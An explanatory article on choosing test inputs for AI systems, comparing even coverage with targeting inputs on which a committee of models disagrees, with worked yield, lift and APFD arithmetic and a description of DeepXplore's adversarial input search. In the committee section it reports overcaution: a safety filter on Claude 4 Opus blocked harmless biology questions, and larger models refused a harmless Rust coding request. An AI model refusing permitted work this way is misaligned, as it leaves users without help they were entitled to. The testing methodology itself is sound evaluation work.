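# Choosing adversarial test inputs for AI systems: even coverage or regions where models disagree

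## What does it mean to test where models disagree?

People who test an AI system can check only a small fraction of the inputs it will receive in use, so they have to choose which ones to test. Suppose a tester has collected 10,000 prompts of the kind users send to a chatbot, but she can pay to have only 500 of the answers judged. She has to decide which 500 prompts will tell her the most about the system.

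The chatbot is her target model, the system whose failures she wants to find. The 10,000 prompts are the candidate pool, inputs that nobody has yet labelled with the right answer. An oracle decides whether an answer is acceptable. It may be an answer key, a person, or another model acting as a judge. The budget is the number of verdicts she can get from the oracle, and a failure is an input for which the oracle rejects the target's answer. *DeepSample* (2024), a study of sampling methods for testing neural networks, uses the same setup, with a large set of unlabelled inputs, a far smaller subset to label, and a human oracle who supplies the expected output and compares it with the actual one.

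Running the chatbot on all 10,000 prompts costs little, and almost all of the expense is in the oracle, which judges whether the answers are correct. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that several annotators usually check one another's labels, and that fields such as medical diagnosis need specialists. Software engineers call this the test oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines it as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour on a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. If a program could check every answer for free, as it can with arithmetic, the tester would check all 10,000 and wouldn't need a policy for choosing among them.

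A test input is adversarial when somebody has chosen it or built it to provoke a failure. Much of the research concerns inputs that an attacker builds, typically by adding a tiny distortion to an image. But choosing unaltered photographs can be enough, as Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues showed in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies and deleted those that a pair of image classifiers could recognise, which left 8,925. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear, which reduced the total to 1,452, and picked 80 of these by hand. They did the same for 199 other classes, and a classifier not used in the filtering got about 2% of the finished set right. Internet users had already tagged the photographs, so the filter could compare each prediction with a label. The tester with the 10,000 prompts has no labels, so she needs a sign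 of failure that she can read without them.

One policy does without such signs. Even coverage spreads the tests across the input space and ignores any guess about where the failures lie. It comes in several forms:

- Random sampling gives every prompt the same chance of selection and, in the version that *DeepGD* (2023) uses as a baseline, never draws the same prompt twice.
- Spacing by distance picks prompts that lie far apart on some numerical measure of similarity, so that near-duplicates do not use up the budget.
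- Filling a list means working through fixed categories (25 prompts on each of 20 topics, say) or through the target's internal states, as with neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test input activates above a set threshold.

The other policy uses a committee of several models, or of several variants of one model that differ in, for example, random seed or size. The tester runs the whole committee on all 10,000 prompts and starts by sending the oracle the prompts on which the outputs differ. A disagreement score measures how much they differ, and the prompts that score above a chosen threshold form the high-disagreement region. This policy takes more computation than even coverage but no additional verdicts.

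### What a disagreement reveals

Suppose two models are asked what year a bridge opened, and one answers 1847 and the other 1874. Because only one year can be correct, the tester knows that at least one model is wrong before paying anyone to look up the date. She doesn't know which one, or whether both are wrong.

If both models answer 1847, they may both be right or both be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, builds a formal logic on the fact that disagreement rules out both experts being 100% correct, while complete agreement rules out nothing. Even agreement among many models is weaker evidence of correctness than their number suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that a panel of ten language models acting as judges provided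 about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges would.

Disagreement also implies error only when a question has one right answer. Two models can write different poems on request without either poem being bad. For this reason, Corrada-Emmanuel restricts his logic to tasks with a finite set of possible answers, though he notes that it can still apply to the judges of open-ended work. He argues in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) that if two judges differ over which tasks a third model completed correctly, at least one judge has made a mistake. The judges' disagreement doesn't prove anything about the model they graded.

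### Two origins

Choosing inputs on which models disagree goes back to active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm selects examples for a human to label. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of models on the same data, then requesting the label of an input that half the committee classifies as positive and half as negative.

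A simple illustration is a guessing game. A number is hidden between 0 and 1, and the learner can name a number and hear whether it is higher or lower than the hidden one. Ten random questions leave, on average, a sixth of the range in doubt, while ten questions that each halve the remaining interval leave less than a thousandth. A committee whose members hold different guesses, all consistent with the answers so far, roughly finds the middle of the interval, because numbers near the middle split the committee evenly. In this game, the committee's error falls exponentially with the number of questions, whereas the error from random questions falls only as an inverse power of that number.

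Seung and colleagues wanted to learn a rule from few labels, whereas a tester wants to find errors in a finished system. In their setting, inputs that cause disagreement serve both purposes, because when a large committee splits evenly, any single member has about an even chance of being wrong. This holds only because nothing known about the true rule distinguishes it from the committee members' rules. That assumption fails when the models share a blind spot. Seung and colleagues studied two toy models and left open how far the behaviour generalises. They also noted that screening random inputs until one provoked disagreement took longer as the learners improved.

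Software testers developed a similar procedure, which McKeeman's *Differential Testing for Software* (1998) presents as a way to save human effort by using more computer time. McKeeman's team at the computer maker Digital was testing C compilers, the programs that turn C source code into something a machine can run. The team generated test programs automatically and ran each one through several compilers. If one compiler gave a different result, the team had a candidate bug. If all of them ran to completion with the same output, the system discarded the test. Few tests produced a difference, but millions of tests still yielded a steady supply of bugs, and people had to look only at those few.

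He acknowledged complications, most of which also arise with AI models. Two compilers may differ and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some behaviour open. The method also keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it. Most of the bugs found at Digital were in the comparison compilers rather than the company's own. Similarly, if a tester compares a single target model with a committee of weak models, they will disagree often, but mostly because of errors in the other models.

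Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, applied differential testing to neural networks. They reasoned that if one self-driving system steers left where the others steer right, one of them is probably wrong, so a tester can suspect an error without anyone labelling the road image. Their method alters an input step by step to increase both the difference between the models' outputs and neuron coverage, a measure introduced in the same paper. They included coverage because a search for differences alone may keep finding errors with the same root cause.

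### Finding failures, finding kinds of failure, estimating a rate

That worry points to a confusion in much of the literature. "Finding more failures" can mean several things, and a policy that works well for one purpose may work badly for another.

The simplest aim is to find as many failures as possible within the budget, but a count of failures doesn't show how many separate causes they have. Suppose one batch of 500 prompts turns up 120 failures, 110 of them because the chatbot misreads dates, while another batch turns up only 40 failures with a dozen separate causes. A developer who wants to repair the system would probably prefer the second batch. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) gives an example of two test sets in which the less diverse set has the higher failure rate, but its failures are nearly copies of one another. An underlying cause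 is usually called a fault, to distinguish it from the failures it produces, and *CAFD* (2026) calls comparisons of fault detection by failure rate "highly misleading".

Counting faults is harder than counting failures. *CAFD* converts each failing image into numerical features, groups similar images into clusters and treats each cluster as one fault. It relies on earlier observations that failures in the same cluster tend to have the same root cause. This is reasonable, but the result is an estimate that depends on the features and the clustering, so it deserves less trust than a simple count of wrong answers.

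A tester may also want to know how often the system fails in ordinary use. Few methods of estimating this are simpler than random sampling. If 20 of 500 random prompts fail, she estimates a failure rate of 4%. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) gives a variance formula that implies a standard error of about 0.85 percentage points when the pool holds 10,000 prompts. The batch with 120 failures would suggest a rate of 24%, but only because of how she picked the prompts. However, the random sample gives her only 20 failures to learn from, and she would find fewer if the system were more reliable.

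Guerriero and colleagues describe this as a choice between tests that expose failures but do not represent actual use and tests that represent actual use but expose few failures. They also show that a tester can avoid this choice by giving every input a known probability of selection, favouring suspicious inputs, and then correcting for that in the estimate. In their experiments, such a method found 5 to 30 times as many failures as existing sampling techniques with the same number of tests, at similar precision. The correction is not possible if the tester takes only the 500 prompts with the highest disagreement scores, because the other prompts had no chance of selection.

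### Yardsticks

Most measures of success concern the first aim, the number of failures. For example, suppose the target fails on 400 of the 10,000 prompts. The committee is the target and one other model, and the two disagree on 1,000 prompts. The target is wrong on 240 of those.

Yield is the share of tested inputs that are failures. Testing 500 prompts drawn at random from the 1,000 disagreements should find about 120 failures, a yield of 24%. Lift is that yield divided by the yield of random sampling from the whole pool. Random sampling yields 4%, so the lift is 6. Recall is the share of all failures in the pool that lie in the selected region, which here is 240 of 400, or 60%. The other 160 are shared failures, on which both models give the same wrong answer, so testing only disagreements will miss them despite the high lift.

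Li and colleagues use test-relative coverage, a measure related to recall. It divides the number of failures found by the number of tests or the number of failures in the pool, whichever is smaller. If the pool contains 400 failures and the budget is 50 tests, a method can find at most 50, so it is not penalised for missing the other 350.

AUROC and APFD judge the disagreement score as a way of ranking inputs and need no threshold. Five prompts are enough to show both.

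| Prompt | Disagreement score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | failure |
| B | 0.6 | success |
| C | 0.4 | failure |
| D | 0.3 | success |
| E | 0.1 | success |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Two failures and three successes make six pairs. Failure A outranks all three successes, and failure C outranks D and E but not B, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5.

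APFD, the average percentage of fault detection, measures how early the failures come when the tester works down an ordered list. (The "fault" in the name is a single failing input.) It suits a tester who does not know how far her money will stretch, and who therefore puts the whole pool in order and stops when the budget runs out. For N inputs of which M are failures,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N).

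Here the failures are at positions 1 and 3, so APFD is 1 − 4/10 + 1/10 = 0.7, or 70 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A random order averages 50. The best possible order of these five prompts scores only 80, because the second failure cannot also come first.

The highest possible APFD is 100 minus half the percentage of failures in the pool, so APFD values from different pools are awkward to compare. Two of the image classifiers that Li and colleagues tested have accuracies of 92.47% and 80.30%. A perfect ordering would score about 96 for the first and 90 for the second. The highest possible AUROC does not depend on the failure rate. When no scores tie, the two measures carry the same information about a given pool, because APFD's distance from one half equals AUROC's distance from one half multiplied by the share of successes.

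One ordering by neuron coverage scored between 49.3 and 50.9 in all 18 settings that Li and colleagues tried, no better than shuffling the list. The replication study *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) likewise found that most orderings of this type hardly beat chance. In Li and colleagues' comparison, ordering by entropy, a measure of how evenly a single model spreads its probability over the possible answers, scored between 77.8 and 90.6 on the unaltered test sets. These scores measure only how early failures appear, and an ordering that scores 50 might still reach more kinds of failure.

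The measures also differ in what a tester must know to use them. She can compute yield from the verdicts she has collected, but lift also requires a random sample. Recall, AUROC and APFD require a verdict on every input in the pool, and she can get only 500. Researchers can report these three because they use benchmarks that are already labeled and hide the labels from the selection method. The tester can only estimate them, and to do so she must use some of her verdicts on prompts where the models agree.

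## When can targeting disagreement find more failures than even coverage?

Suppose the developer improves the chatbot, so that it now fails on 200 of the 10,000 prompts instead of 400. The high-disagreement region still contains 1,000 prompts, including 120 of the failures, and the tester can still get at most 500 verdicts. She should find about 10 failures if she draws 500 prompts at random from the whole pool, where the chatbot fails on 2% of prompts, and about 60 if she draws them at random from the region, where it fails on 12%. These counts would vary between draws, with standard deviations of about 3 and 5, but she would almost always find more failures by drawing from the region.

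She finds more only because failures are denser in the region than in the pool. If 2% of the region failed, she would find about 10 either way, and if 1% failed, she would do better to ignore the committee. Write N for the number of inputs in the pool and F for the number of failures among them, and write R and f for the same two numbers in the region. Then

lift = (f / R) / (F / N) = (f / F) / (R / N) = recall / (region's share of the pool).

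In the example, the region contains 60% of the failures (its recall) and 10% of the pool, so the lift is 6. Targeting raises the yield exactly when the region's share of the failures exceeds its share of the inputs. Testing a region with 60% of the failures would therefore be no better than random sampling if the region also held 60% of the inputs.

Yield cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed N / F, which is 50 here. If the chatbot failed on half of its prompts, no selection method could do more than double the yield of random sampling. Targeting disagreement can therefore improve most on random sampling when the model being tested is fairly reliable.

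Missing the 80 failures outside the region hardly matters with 500 tests, but it matters when the tester can run many more. After 1,000 tests she has exhausted the region and found 120 failures, against about 20 from a random sample of the same size. If she stopped there, random sampling would catch up at 6,000 tests. She would presumably move on to the other 9,000 prompts, but fewer than 1% of those fail, so each further test is less likely to find a failure than a random test was at the start.

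### How the models' errors determine the lift

The lift of 6 was an assumption. A case with two models and yes/no questions shows where such a number comes from. The target is wrong on a share p of the inputs, its companion is wrong on a share q, and both are wrong on a share j. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so two wrong models always agree. The models disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens to the target alone on a share p − j of the inputs and to the companion alone on a share q − j. The region is therefore p + q − 2j of the pool, and

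yield = (p − j) / (p + q − 2j),

recall = (p − j) / p.

The table applies these formulas to a pool of 10,000 questions and a target that gets 500 of them wrong, so p is 5%. "Independent" means the companion is equally likely to be wrong whether the target is right or wrong, so j = p × q.

| Companion | Disagreements | Target failures among them | Yield | Lift | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 5%, independent (j = 0.25%) | 950 | 475 | 50% | 10 | 95% |
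| Wrong on 5%, correlated (j = 3%) | 400 | 200 | 50% | 10 | 40% |
| Wrong on 30%, independent (j = 1.5%) | 3,200 | 350 | 11% | 2.2 | 70% |

With a weak companion, most verdicts are spent on inputs that the target got right. Of the 3,200 disagreements in the last row, 2,850 are the companion's own errors, so 500 tests find about 55 failures of the target. The same number of tests would find about 250 with the independent companion that is wrong on only 5%. But 55 is still more than twice the 25 that a random sample would find, and a tester with more money could find up to 70% of the failures by testing more of the disagreements. As long as its errors are independent, a companion raises the yield whenever it is right more than half the time. With q at 50%, the models disagree on half of the pool and half of the failures lie there, so the lift is 1.

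Correlated errors leave more of the target's failures outside the region where the models disagree. The second companion is as accurate as the first and gives the same yield, but its region contains only 200 of the 500 failures. A tester with 500 verdicts would finish the region after 400 and have to use the other 100 on inputs on which the models agree, where about 3% of the target's answers are wrong.

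She could not detect this from the yield. When two models have the same error rate, half of their disagreements are the target's errors, whatever the value of j. Suppose the models disagree on 4% of the questions and the target is wrong in half of those cases. The target may be wrong on 5% of the pool, with most of its errors shared by the companion, in which case she has missed 300 failures. Or it may be wrong on only about 2%, with errors independent of the companion's, in which case she has missed about four. She can tell these cases apart only by checking answers to questions where the models agree.

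Targeting disagreement can find fewer failures than random sampling when the companion is inaccurate and shares most of the target's errors. Suppose the companion is wrong on 30% of the questions, including four fifths of those the target gets wrong, so that both are wrong on 4% of the pool (j = 4%). The models then disagree on 27% of the pool, but the target is wrong on only 1% of the pool within that region. The yield is 3.7%, below the 5% of a random sample. With these error rates, targeting stops helping once the companion shares about 72% of the target's errors. This could easily happen if the companion is a smaller model from the same family that gets wrong nearly everything the target does, and much else. How strongly the errors of real models correlate is an empirical question, covered in the section on missed failures.

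For a given rate of joint errors, targeting disagreement works worst on yes/no questions, because two wrong models always give the same answer. When a question has more than two possible answers, they may give different wrong answers. If the target and the correlated companion in the second row give the same wrong answer on only half of the questions that both get wrong, the other half now count as disagreements, and all of them are failures of the target. The yield rises from 50% to 64% and recall from 40% to 70%.

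### What the scoring may cost

The comparison so far has given both policies 500 verdicts, although targeting also needs the committee's outputs. To make it fair, suppose that the tester has a fixed budget and must pay for the scoring out of it. If scoring takes a share s of the budget, she can afford only 1 − s times as many tests, and each of them is L times as likely to find a failure, where L is the lift. She comes out ahead if (1 − s) × L is greater than 1, which means

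s < 1 − 1 / L.

With a lift of 6, targeting finds more failures than random testing as long as scoring uses less than five sixths of the budget. When scoring uses exactly five sixths, the rest pays for about 83 tests, which find 10 failures, as many as 500 random tests would. With the weak companion's lift of 2.2, scoring must use less than a little over half of the budget for targeting to find more.

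The tester doesn't have to score the whole pool. If the models disagree on one input in ten, she has to score about ten inputs for each disagreement she tests. If scoring an input cost half as much as a verdict, each targeted test would cost as much as six random ones, and targeting would lose its advantage. In general, targeting has an advantage only if the cost of scoring an input, as a fraction of the cost of a verdict, is less than recall minus the region's share of the pool, which here is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

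This condition is usually easy to meet with human judges. If a verdict costs $5 and scoring an input costs 5 cents, the tester can afford 454 targeted tests instead of 500 and should find about 54 failures instead of 60. The condition is harder to meet when the oracle is a model. Recall minus the region's share is always less than 1, so if scoring an input costs as much as a verdict, targeting can't find more failures than even coverage on the same budget. If running the committee on a prompt costs as much as having a judge model assess the answer, the tester should skip the committee and have every answer judged.

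Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, worked out a similar break-even point for ordinary software. In their model, a random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units, both including the time to check the result. They divide the input space into parts so that either every input in a part reveals the same error or none reveals any. Their idealised systematic method tests each part exactly once, in random order, while random testing may test the same part more than once.

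In one of their examples there are 1,000 parts of equal size, 15 of which contain an error, and a systematic test takes twice as long as a random one. After 800 units of time, the systematic method has found 6 errors on average and random testing about 8. They draw level after 1,600 units with 12 errors each, and from then on the systematic method is ahead. For a budget of n time units and k parts, the systematic method can find at least as many errors as random testing only if

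c ≤ (n / k) / (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ),

where q is the share of the input space taken up by the smallest part that contains an error. In the example, with n = 1,600, this gives a limit of 2.

Böhme and Paul also considered a tester who wants to cover parts that together make up a share x of all inputs. In this case c, the time a systematic test takes divided by the time a random one takes, may not exceed roughly 1 / (ex(1 − x)), where e is about 2.718. To cover 90% of the inputs when a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41 milliseconds. For 99% coverage, the formula allows a systematic test to take about 37 times as long as a random one, but in their simulations the actual limit never exceeded 7.

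Random testing did badly in the simulations when most of the parts were tiny. In those cases it found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests, and the systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still match it. No real technique is as good as the simulated systematic method, which never tests the same part twice and would eventually prove the program correct. The simulations also assume that an input that fails once always fails, which is not true of a chatbot that varies its answers.

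Their results differ from the break-even formula above in two ways that matter for disagreement: they count distinct errors rather than failing inputs, and their systematic method gains on random testing over time because random testing increasingly repeats itself. They therefore recommend starting with random tests and switching to the systematic method once the expected wait for the next discovery exceeds c. Targeting disagreement has its advantage at the beginning and loses it when the region runs out of inputs, so if the aim is only to count failures, the same reasoning favours the opposite order, with targeting first.

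### Partition testing

A threshold on the disagreement score divides the pool in two. Software testers have studied such divisions since the 1980s as partition testing, in which the tester divides the inputs into non-overlapping subdomains and draws some tests from each. The tester might group inputs by the program feature they use or the path they take through its code. Most people expected partition testing to work much better than drawing tests at random, which doesn't use what the tester knows about the program.

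Duran and Ntafos tested that expectation by simulation in 1984 and found almost no difference between partition testing and random testing. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) describe and repeat the simulation in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*. In one version, partition testing took one test from each of 25 subdomains. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of a failure rate of at least 98%, and otherwise fewer than 5% of its inputs failed. On average, 32 random tests were as likely to find at least one failure as the 25 partition tests, so a tester might well prefer running a few more tests to defining subdomains.

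A calculation in Hamlet and Taylor explains why the gap is so small. If there are K subdomains of equal size, and every input in one of them fails while all other inputs pass, then one test per subdomain is certain to find a failure. K random tests all miss the failing subdomain with probability (1 − 1/K)ᴷ, which approaches 37% as K grows. Random testing is therefore about 63% as effective as partition testing, even on assumptions that strongly favour partition testing.

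Hamlet and Taylor then looked for conditions that would widen the gap between partition and random testing. Making the subdomains more uniform, so that nearly all inputs in each either failed or passed, had little effect. Making the bad subdomains small had more effect, because random tests seldom landed in them, and random testing fell to 77% of the effectiveness of partition testing. Another simulation used 24 hidden subdomains and one exposed one, and kept the overall failure rate constant. When that rate was low, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden subdomain had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. If the chance was only 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because partition testing used tests on subdomains that usually contained no failures.

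They concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures can occur. A few subdomains with failure rates far above average help more than many neatly defined ones with ordinary rates. This supports targeting disagreement, which is an attempt to find one such subdomain. It also means that dividing the pool by disagreement score helps only if the score separates failures from successes.

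Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, proved that if all subdomains have the same size and receive the same number of tests, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure. With other allocations it can be much worse, for instance when the subdomains containing the failures are large and receive few tests. Chen and Yu later extended the guarantee to subdomains of any size, if the tester samples all of them at the same rate. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, report that no other allocation is guaranteed to be at least as good as random testing for every program, wherever the failures lie.

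The guarantee is of little help to a tester who wants to find many failures. Proportional allocation would give her 50 prompts from the high-disagreement region and 450 from the rest. She should then find about 6 failures in the region and 4 outside it, for a total of 10, the same as with a random sample. Proportional allocation only raises her chance of finding at least one. Chen and colleagues describe a study of programs with deliberately inserted errors, in which the most refined form of the method, with one test from each of many equal parts, improved on random testing by 7.5% on average, with improvements ranging from insignificant to 27%.

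To find more failures, the tester has to give up the guarantee and sample some subdomains more heavily than others. Chen and Yu (1996), in *On the expected number of failures detected by subdomain testing*, analysed the number of failures she can then expect. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, set out the conditions. Write θ for the failure rate of the whole pool and σ for the share of it that she tests, and θᵢ and σᵢ for the same quantities in subdomain i. She can expect at least as many failures as from random testing if

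(θᵢ − θ)(σᵢ − σ) ≥ 0 for every subdomain i.

This condition means that every subdomain she samples more heavily than average must have at least an average failure rate, and every subdomain she samples more lightly must have at most an average one. If all the products are zero or negative instead, she can expect no more failures than from random testing, and usually fewer. When the only subdomains are the high-disagreement region and everything else, the first condition is the same as the lift condition.

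So targeting disagreement is not safe in the way proportional allocation is. If the region contained 8 of the 200 failures instead of 120, 500 tests there would find 4, fewer than the 10 from a random sample. Chen and colleagues advise testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and they accept that other allocations may be better for testers who know something. The argument for targeting disagreement is that it provides such knowledge, but establishing whether it does requires measurements on real models, because theory cannot settle it.

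Taken to its extreme, the condition implies using every verdict in the subdomain with the highest failure rate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this maximises both the expected number of failures and the chance of finding at least one, but they advise against it. A program with several faults is unlikely to have all its failing inputs in one subdomain, and a tester who looks only there will miss the rest. They add that she may have other aims, such as trying every function of the program. She may also want to estimate the failure rate from the same tests.

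Testing every topic equally, which is one form of even coverage, also loses the guarantee, because it samples some parts of the pool more heavily than others. A tester who takes 25 prompts on each of 20 topics gives every topic 5% of her tests. If questions about medicine make up 1% of the pool, she samples them five times as heavily as a random sample would. She will find more failures than a random sample would if the rare topics are harder than the rest, and fewer if they are easier. She may still have good reason to do this, because a failure on a medical question may matter more than most.

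### Spacing tests apart

If failing inputs lie close together, even coverage can improve on random sampling without any guess about where the failures are. Imagine 100 inputs arranged in a circle, ten of which fail. If the ten are neighbours, five evenly spaced tests have a 50% chance of hitting one, compared with 42% for five random tests. Ten evenly spaced tests are certain to hit one, while ten random tests have a 67% chance. Random tests do worse because two may land side by side, and if the first passes, the second probably will too. If the ten failing inputs are scattered at random around the circle, even spacing gives no advantage.

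Chen, Leung and Mak (2005), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, turned this idea into a method. In a common version, the tester draws a few random candidates, runs the one farthest from its nearest already-tested input, and repeats with new candidates. The method depends on failures forming clusters, as they often do in numerical programs. Engineers have found contiguous regions of failing inputs in missile-launch software and in the shutdown logic of a nuclear reactor.

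Chen, Leung and Mak judge a method by the number of tests it needs to find the first failure, because testers normally stop at that point and fix the program. Random testing needs 1/θ tests on average, where θ is the failure rate, or 50 tests when the rate is 2%. Spacing does much better on this measure than on yield. In the circle, every test has a one in ten chance of failing whether the tests are random or evenly spaced, so ten tests find one failure on average either way, and spacing has a lift of 1. Random testing sometimes finds three failures in the same cluster and sometimes none, whereas spacing finds exactly one every time. Spacing also has a better chance of reaching each cluster, which helps someone who wants to know how many kinds of failure there are.

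Arcuri and Briand objected in 2011 that the time spent computing distances cancels the benefit of spacing tests apart in most practical situations. With ten candidates per test, 500 tests require about 1.2 million distance calculations, and the number grows with the square of the number of tests. Suppose one input in a million fails, and spacing halves the average number of tests needed to find a failure from a million to 500,000. The tester would have to calculate more than a trillion distances to save half a million tests. If each test takes a few microseconds and a program checks the result, random testing would finish far sooner.

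The objection is weaker when a person has to judge each answer. A computer can calculate 1.2 million distances in the time a person needs to read a few answers, so the tester with 500 verdicts can ignore the computing time. Choosing a distance measure is a harder problem for her, because prompts, unlike numbers, have no obvious distance between them. "What is 17 × 24?" and "What is 17 × 25?" are almost identical as text, yet a chatbot may get one right and the other wrong. Spacing will help her only if the prompts that fail are close together by her chosen measure, and she usually can't check that until she has found some failures.

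## How is a disagreement-guided test set up?

A tester who targets disagreement goes through roughly the same steps whatever the system:

1. Collect or generate a candidate pool.
2. Choose a committee.
3. Run every committee member on every input.
4. Give each input a disagreement score.
5. Select a batch of inputs, favouring high scores.
6. Ask the oracle whether the target's output on each of them is a failure.
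7. Use the verdicts to adjust the scores or to steer the generation of new inputs.
8. Select another batch, or stop.

If the verdicts suggest a pattern, such as trouble with dates, she then has to check it on fresh inputs.

### The pool

The simplest pool is a sample of real inputs, like the 10,000 prompts. The failures it exposes are ones that users would meet. But it contains only what users have already asked, and it may produce few disagreements if the target is reliable. A tester can reach rarer situations by generating inputs, but she then can't use her failure count to draw conclusions about ordinary use.

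The generator also limits what a tester can find. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write prompts that set two values against each other. They used three models because each tended towards its own style and topics. Safety measures blocked many requests for high-risk prompts, so the finished pool had too few on biological and chemical dangers. A disagreement score can't fill that gap, because it only ranks inputs already in the pool.

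In *CornerCase*, Singha, Qian and colleagues (2026) generated tests for network software such as web and mail servers. They had a language model extract the rules from a protocol's written specification, one section at a time, and then write inputs just inside and just outside each rule's limit. For example, the mail protocol allows command lines of up to 512 bytes, so natural tests of that rule have 511, 512 and 513 bytes. This method produced up to 22 times as many discrepancies between programs as asking the model for tests in one go. It combines even coverage with a focus on disagreement, since the tests cover the rules evenly and people look only at the tests on which the programs differ.

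### The committee

The choice of committee determines which errors can show up as disagreements at all.

| Committee | What a disagreement can reveal | What tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Models from different developers | Errors peculiar to one developer's data or methods, and differences in policy | Misconceptions common in everyone's training data |
| Different sizes or generations from one family | Effects of scale, or of a change between versions | Errors from the family's shared data and methods |
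| Copies trained from different random seeds | Inputs for which the training data do not settle the answer | Errors that the data taught every copy |
| Checkpoints, copies saved during training | Answers gained or lost between the saves | Errors present throughout |
| A model and its compressed copy | Damage done by compression | Errors that the original already made |
| A model and its fine-tuned or edited copy | Side effects of the change | Errors that the change left alone |

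Before releasing a compressed copy of a trusted model, a developer should compare the copy directly with the original. Finding errors in an untested model requires comparison models whose errors are as independent of its own as possible, and these are more likely to come from another developer.

Comparing models within a family can point to a specific cause of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared Claude 4 Opus with Claude 4 Sonnet on biological topics and traced the systematic differences mainly to a safety filter that ran with Opus. The filter had blocked harmless questions, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The larger model is not always better. On a harmless request for code that used the "unsafe" feature of the programming language Rust, the larger models refused and the smaller ones answered.

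Pei and colleagues used disagreements between two copies of one network to find mislabelled training data. They trained both copies to classify handwritten digits, one with correct labels and one with 30% of the nines labelled as ones. They then generated images that the first copy classified as 9 and the second as 1, and searched the training set for the most similar images. This search identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples.

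Similar models disagree less often, so their disagreements are harder to find. Pei and colleagues made variants of a small digit classifier and counted how many steps their search needed to find an image that the variant and the original classified differently. When the training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, the search found no such image in 1,000 steps. It needed 616 steps on average when they differed by 100 images, and 257 when they differed by 10,000. Changing the number of filters in each layer by one reduced the search to 70 steps.

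The target should usually be a member of the committee. Suppose three models each get 5% of 10,000 yes/no questions wrong, and their errors are independent. The two models other than the target disagree on 950 questions. If the tester uses only those questions, the target fails on 5% of them, the same rate as on the full set, so the lift is 1.

Disagreement between outsiders helps only if models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose 1,000 of the questions are hard, and each model independently gets 41% of these and 1% of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is still 5%. The two outsiders now disagree on about 662 questions, and the target is wrong on about 200 of them, a yield of 30%. If the tester instead compares the target with one outsider, they also disagree on about 662 questions, but the target is wrong on about 331 of them, a yield of 50%. She may still leave the target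 out if it is expensive to run, because she then needs its output only on the inputs she selects. She can also reuse one set of tests for several targets.

As a committee grows, its members disagree on more inputs. Zhang and colleagues ran 12 models on about 300,000 prompts, and at least one pair differed significantly on more than 220,000 of them. That region covers 73% of the pool, so its lift cannot exceed 1.4. With a large committee, the tester therefore needs a stricter condition. She might require that most members differ, which was true of just over 70,000 of these prompts, or that the target differs from all the others. The second condition also avoids using verdicts on errors in the comparison models, the problem McKeeman had with compilers, but it misses every input on which the target makes the same error as the majority.

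### Generating inputs that split the committee

A tester can also construct disagreements instead of searching a pool for them. DeepXplore, the method of Pei and colleagues, is the early model for this. It starts from a seed, an unlabelled input that all the networks in the committee assign to the same class c. It picks one network at random, network j, and alters the input x so as to maximise

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x).

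Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to class c, so the first two terms reward changes that keep this probability high in the other networks and lower it in network j. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a randomly chosen neuron that no earlier test has activated, so it rewards changes that activate that neuron. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

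For example, suppose three networks each give "car" a probability of 0.9, and λ₁ is 1. The first two terms add up to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a change to the image lowers the probability to 0.3 in network j and to 0.8 in the other two, the sum rises to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3.

The search computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the total, moves the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Once network j picks a different class from the others, the search saves the image, records which neurons the image activated, and moves on to the next seed. The method requires access to the networks' internal weights.

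The altered image also has to keep its original meaning, or the networks may disagree only because the picture no longer has a right answer. In most of the image experiments, the search could only brighten or darken the whole picture. One driving network correctly steered left in the original scene but steered right, into the guardrail, in a slightly darker version. In other image experiments, the search could only add black rectangles, which imitated an obstructed or dirty lens. For Android apps, it could add entries to the file that lists an app's components and permissions but could not delete any, so the app would still work.

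Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes, PDF files and Android apps. With 2,000 seeds per run, they found between 789 and 2,000 differences for each network. Each difference took about a second on average to generate on a laptop.

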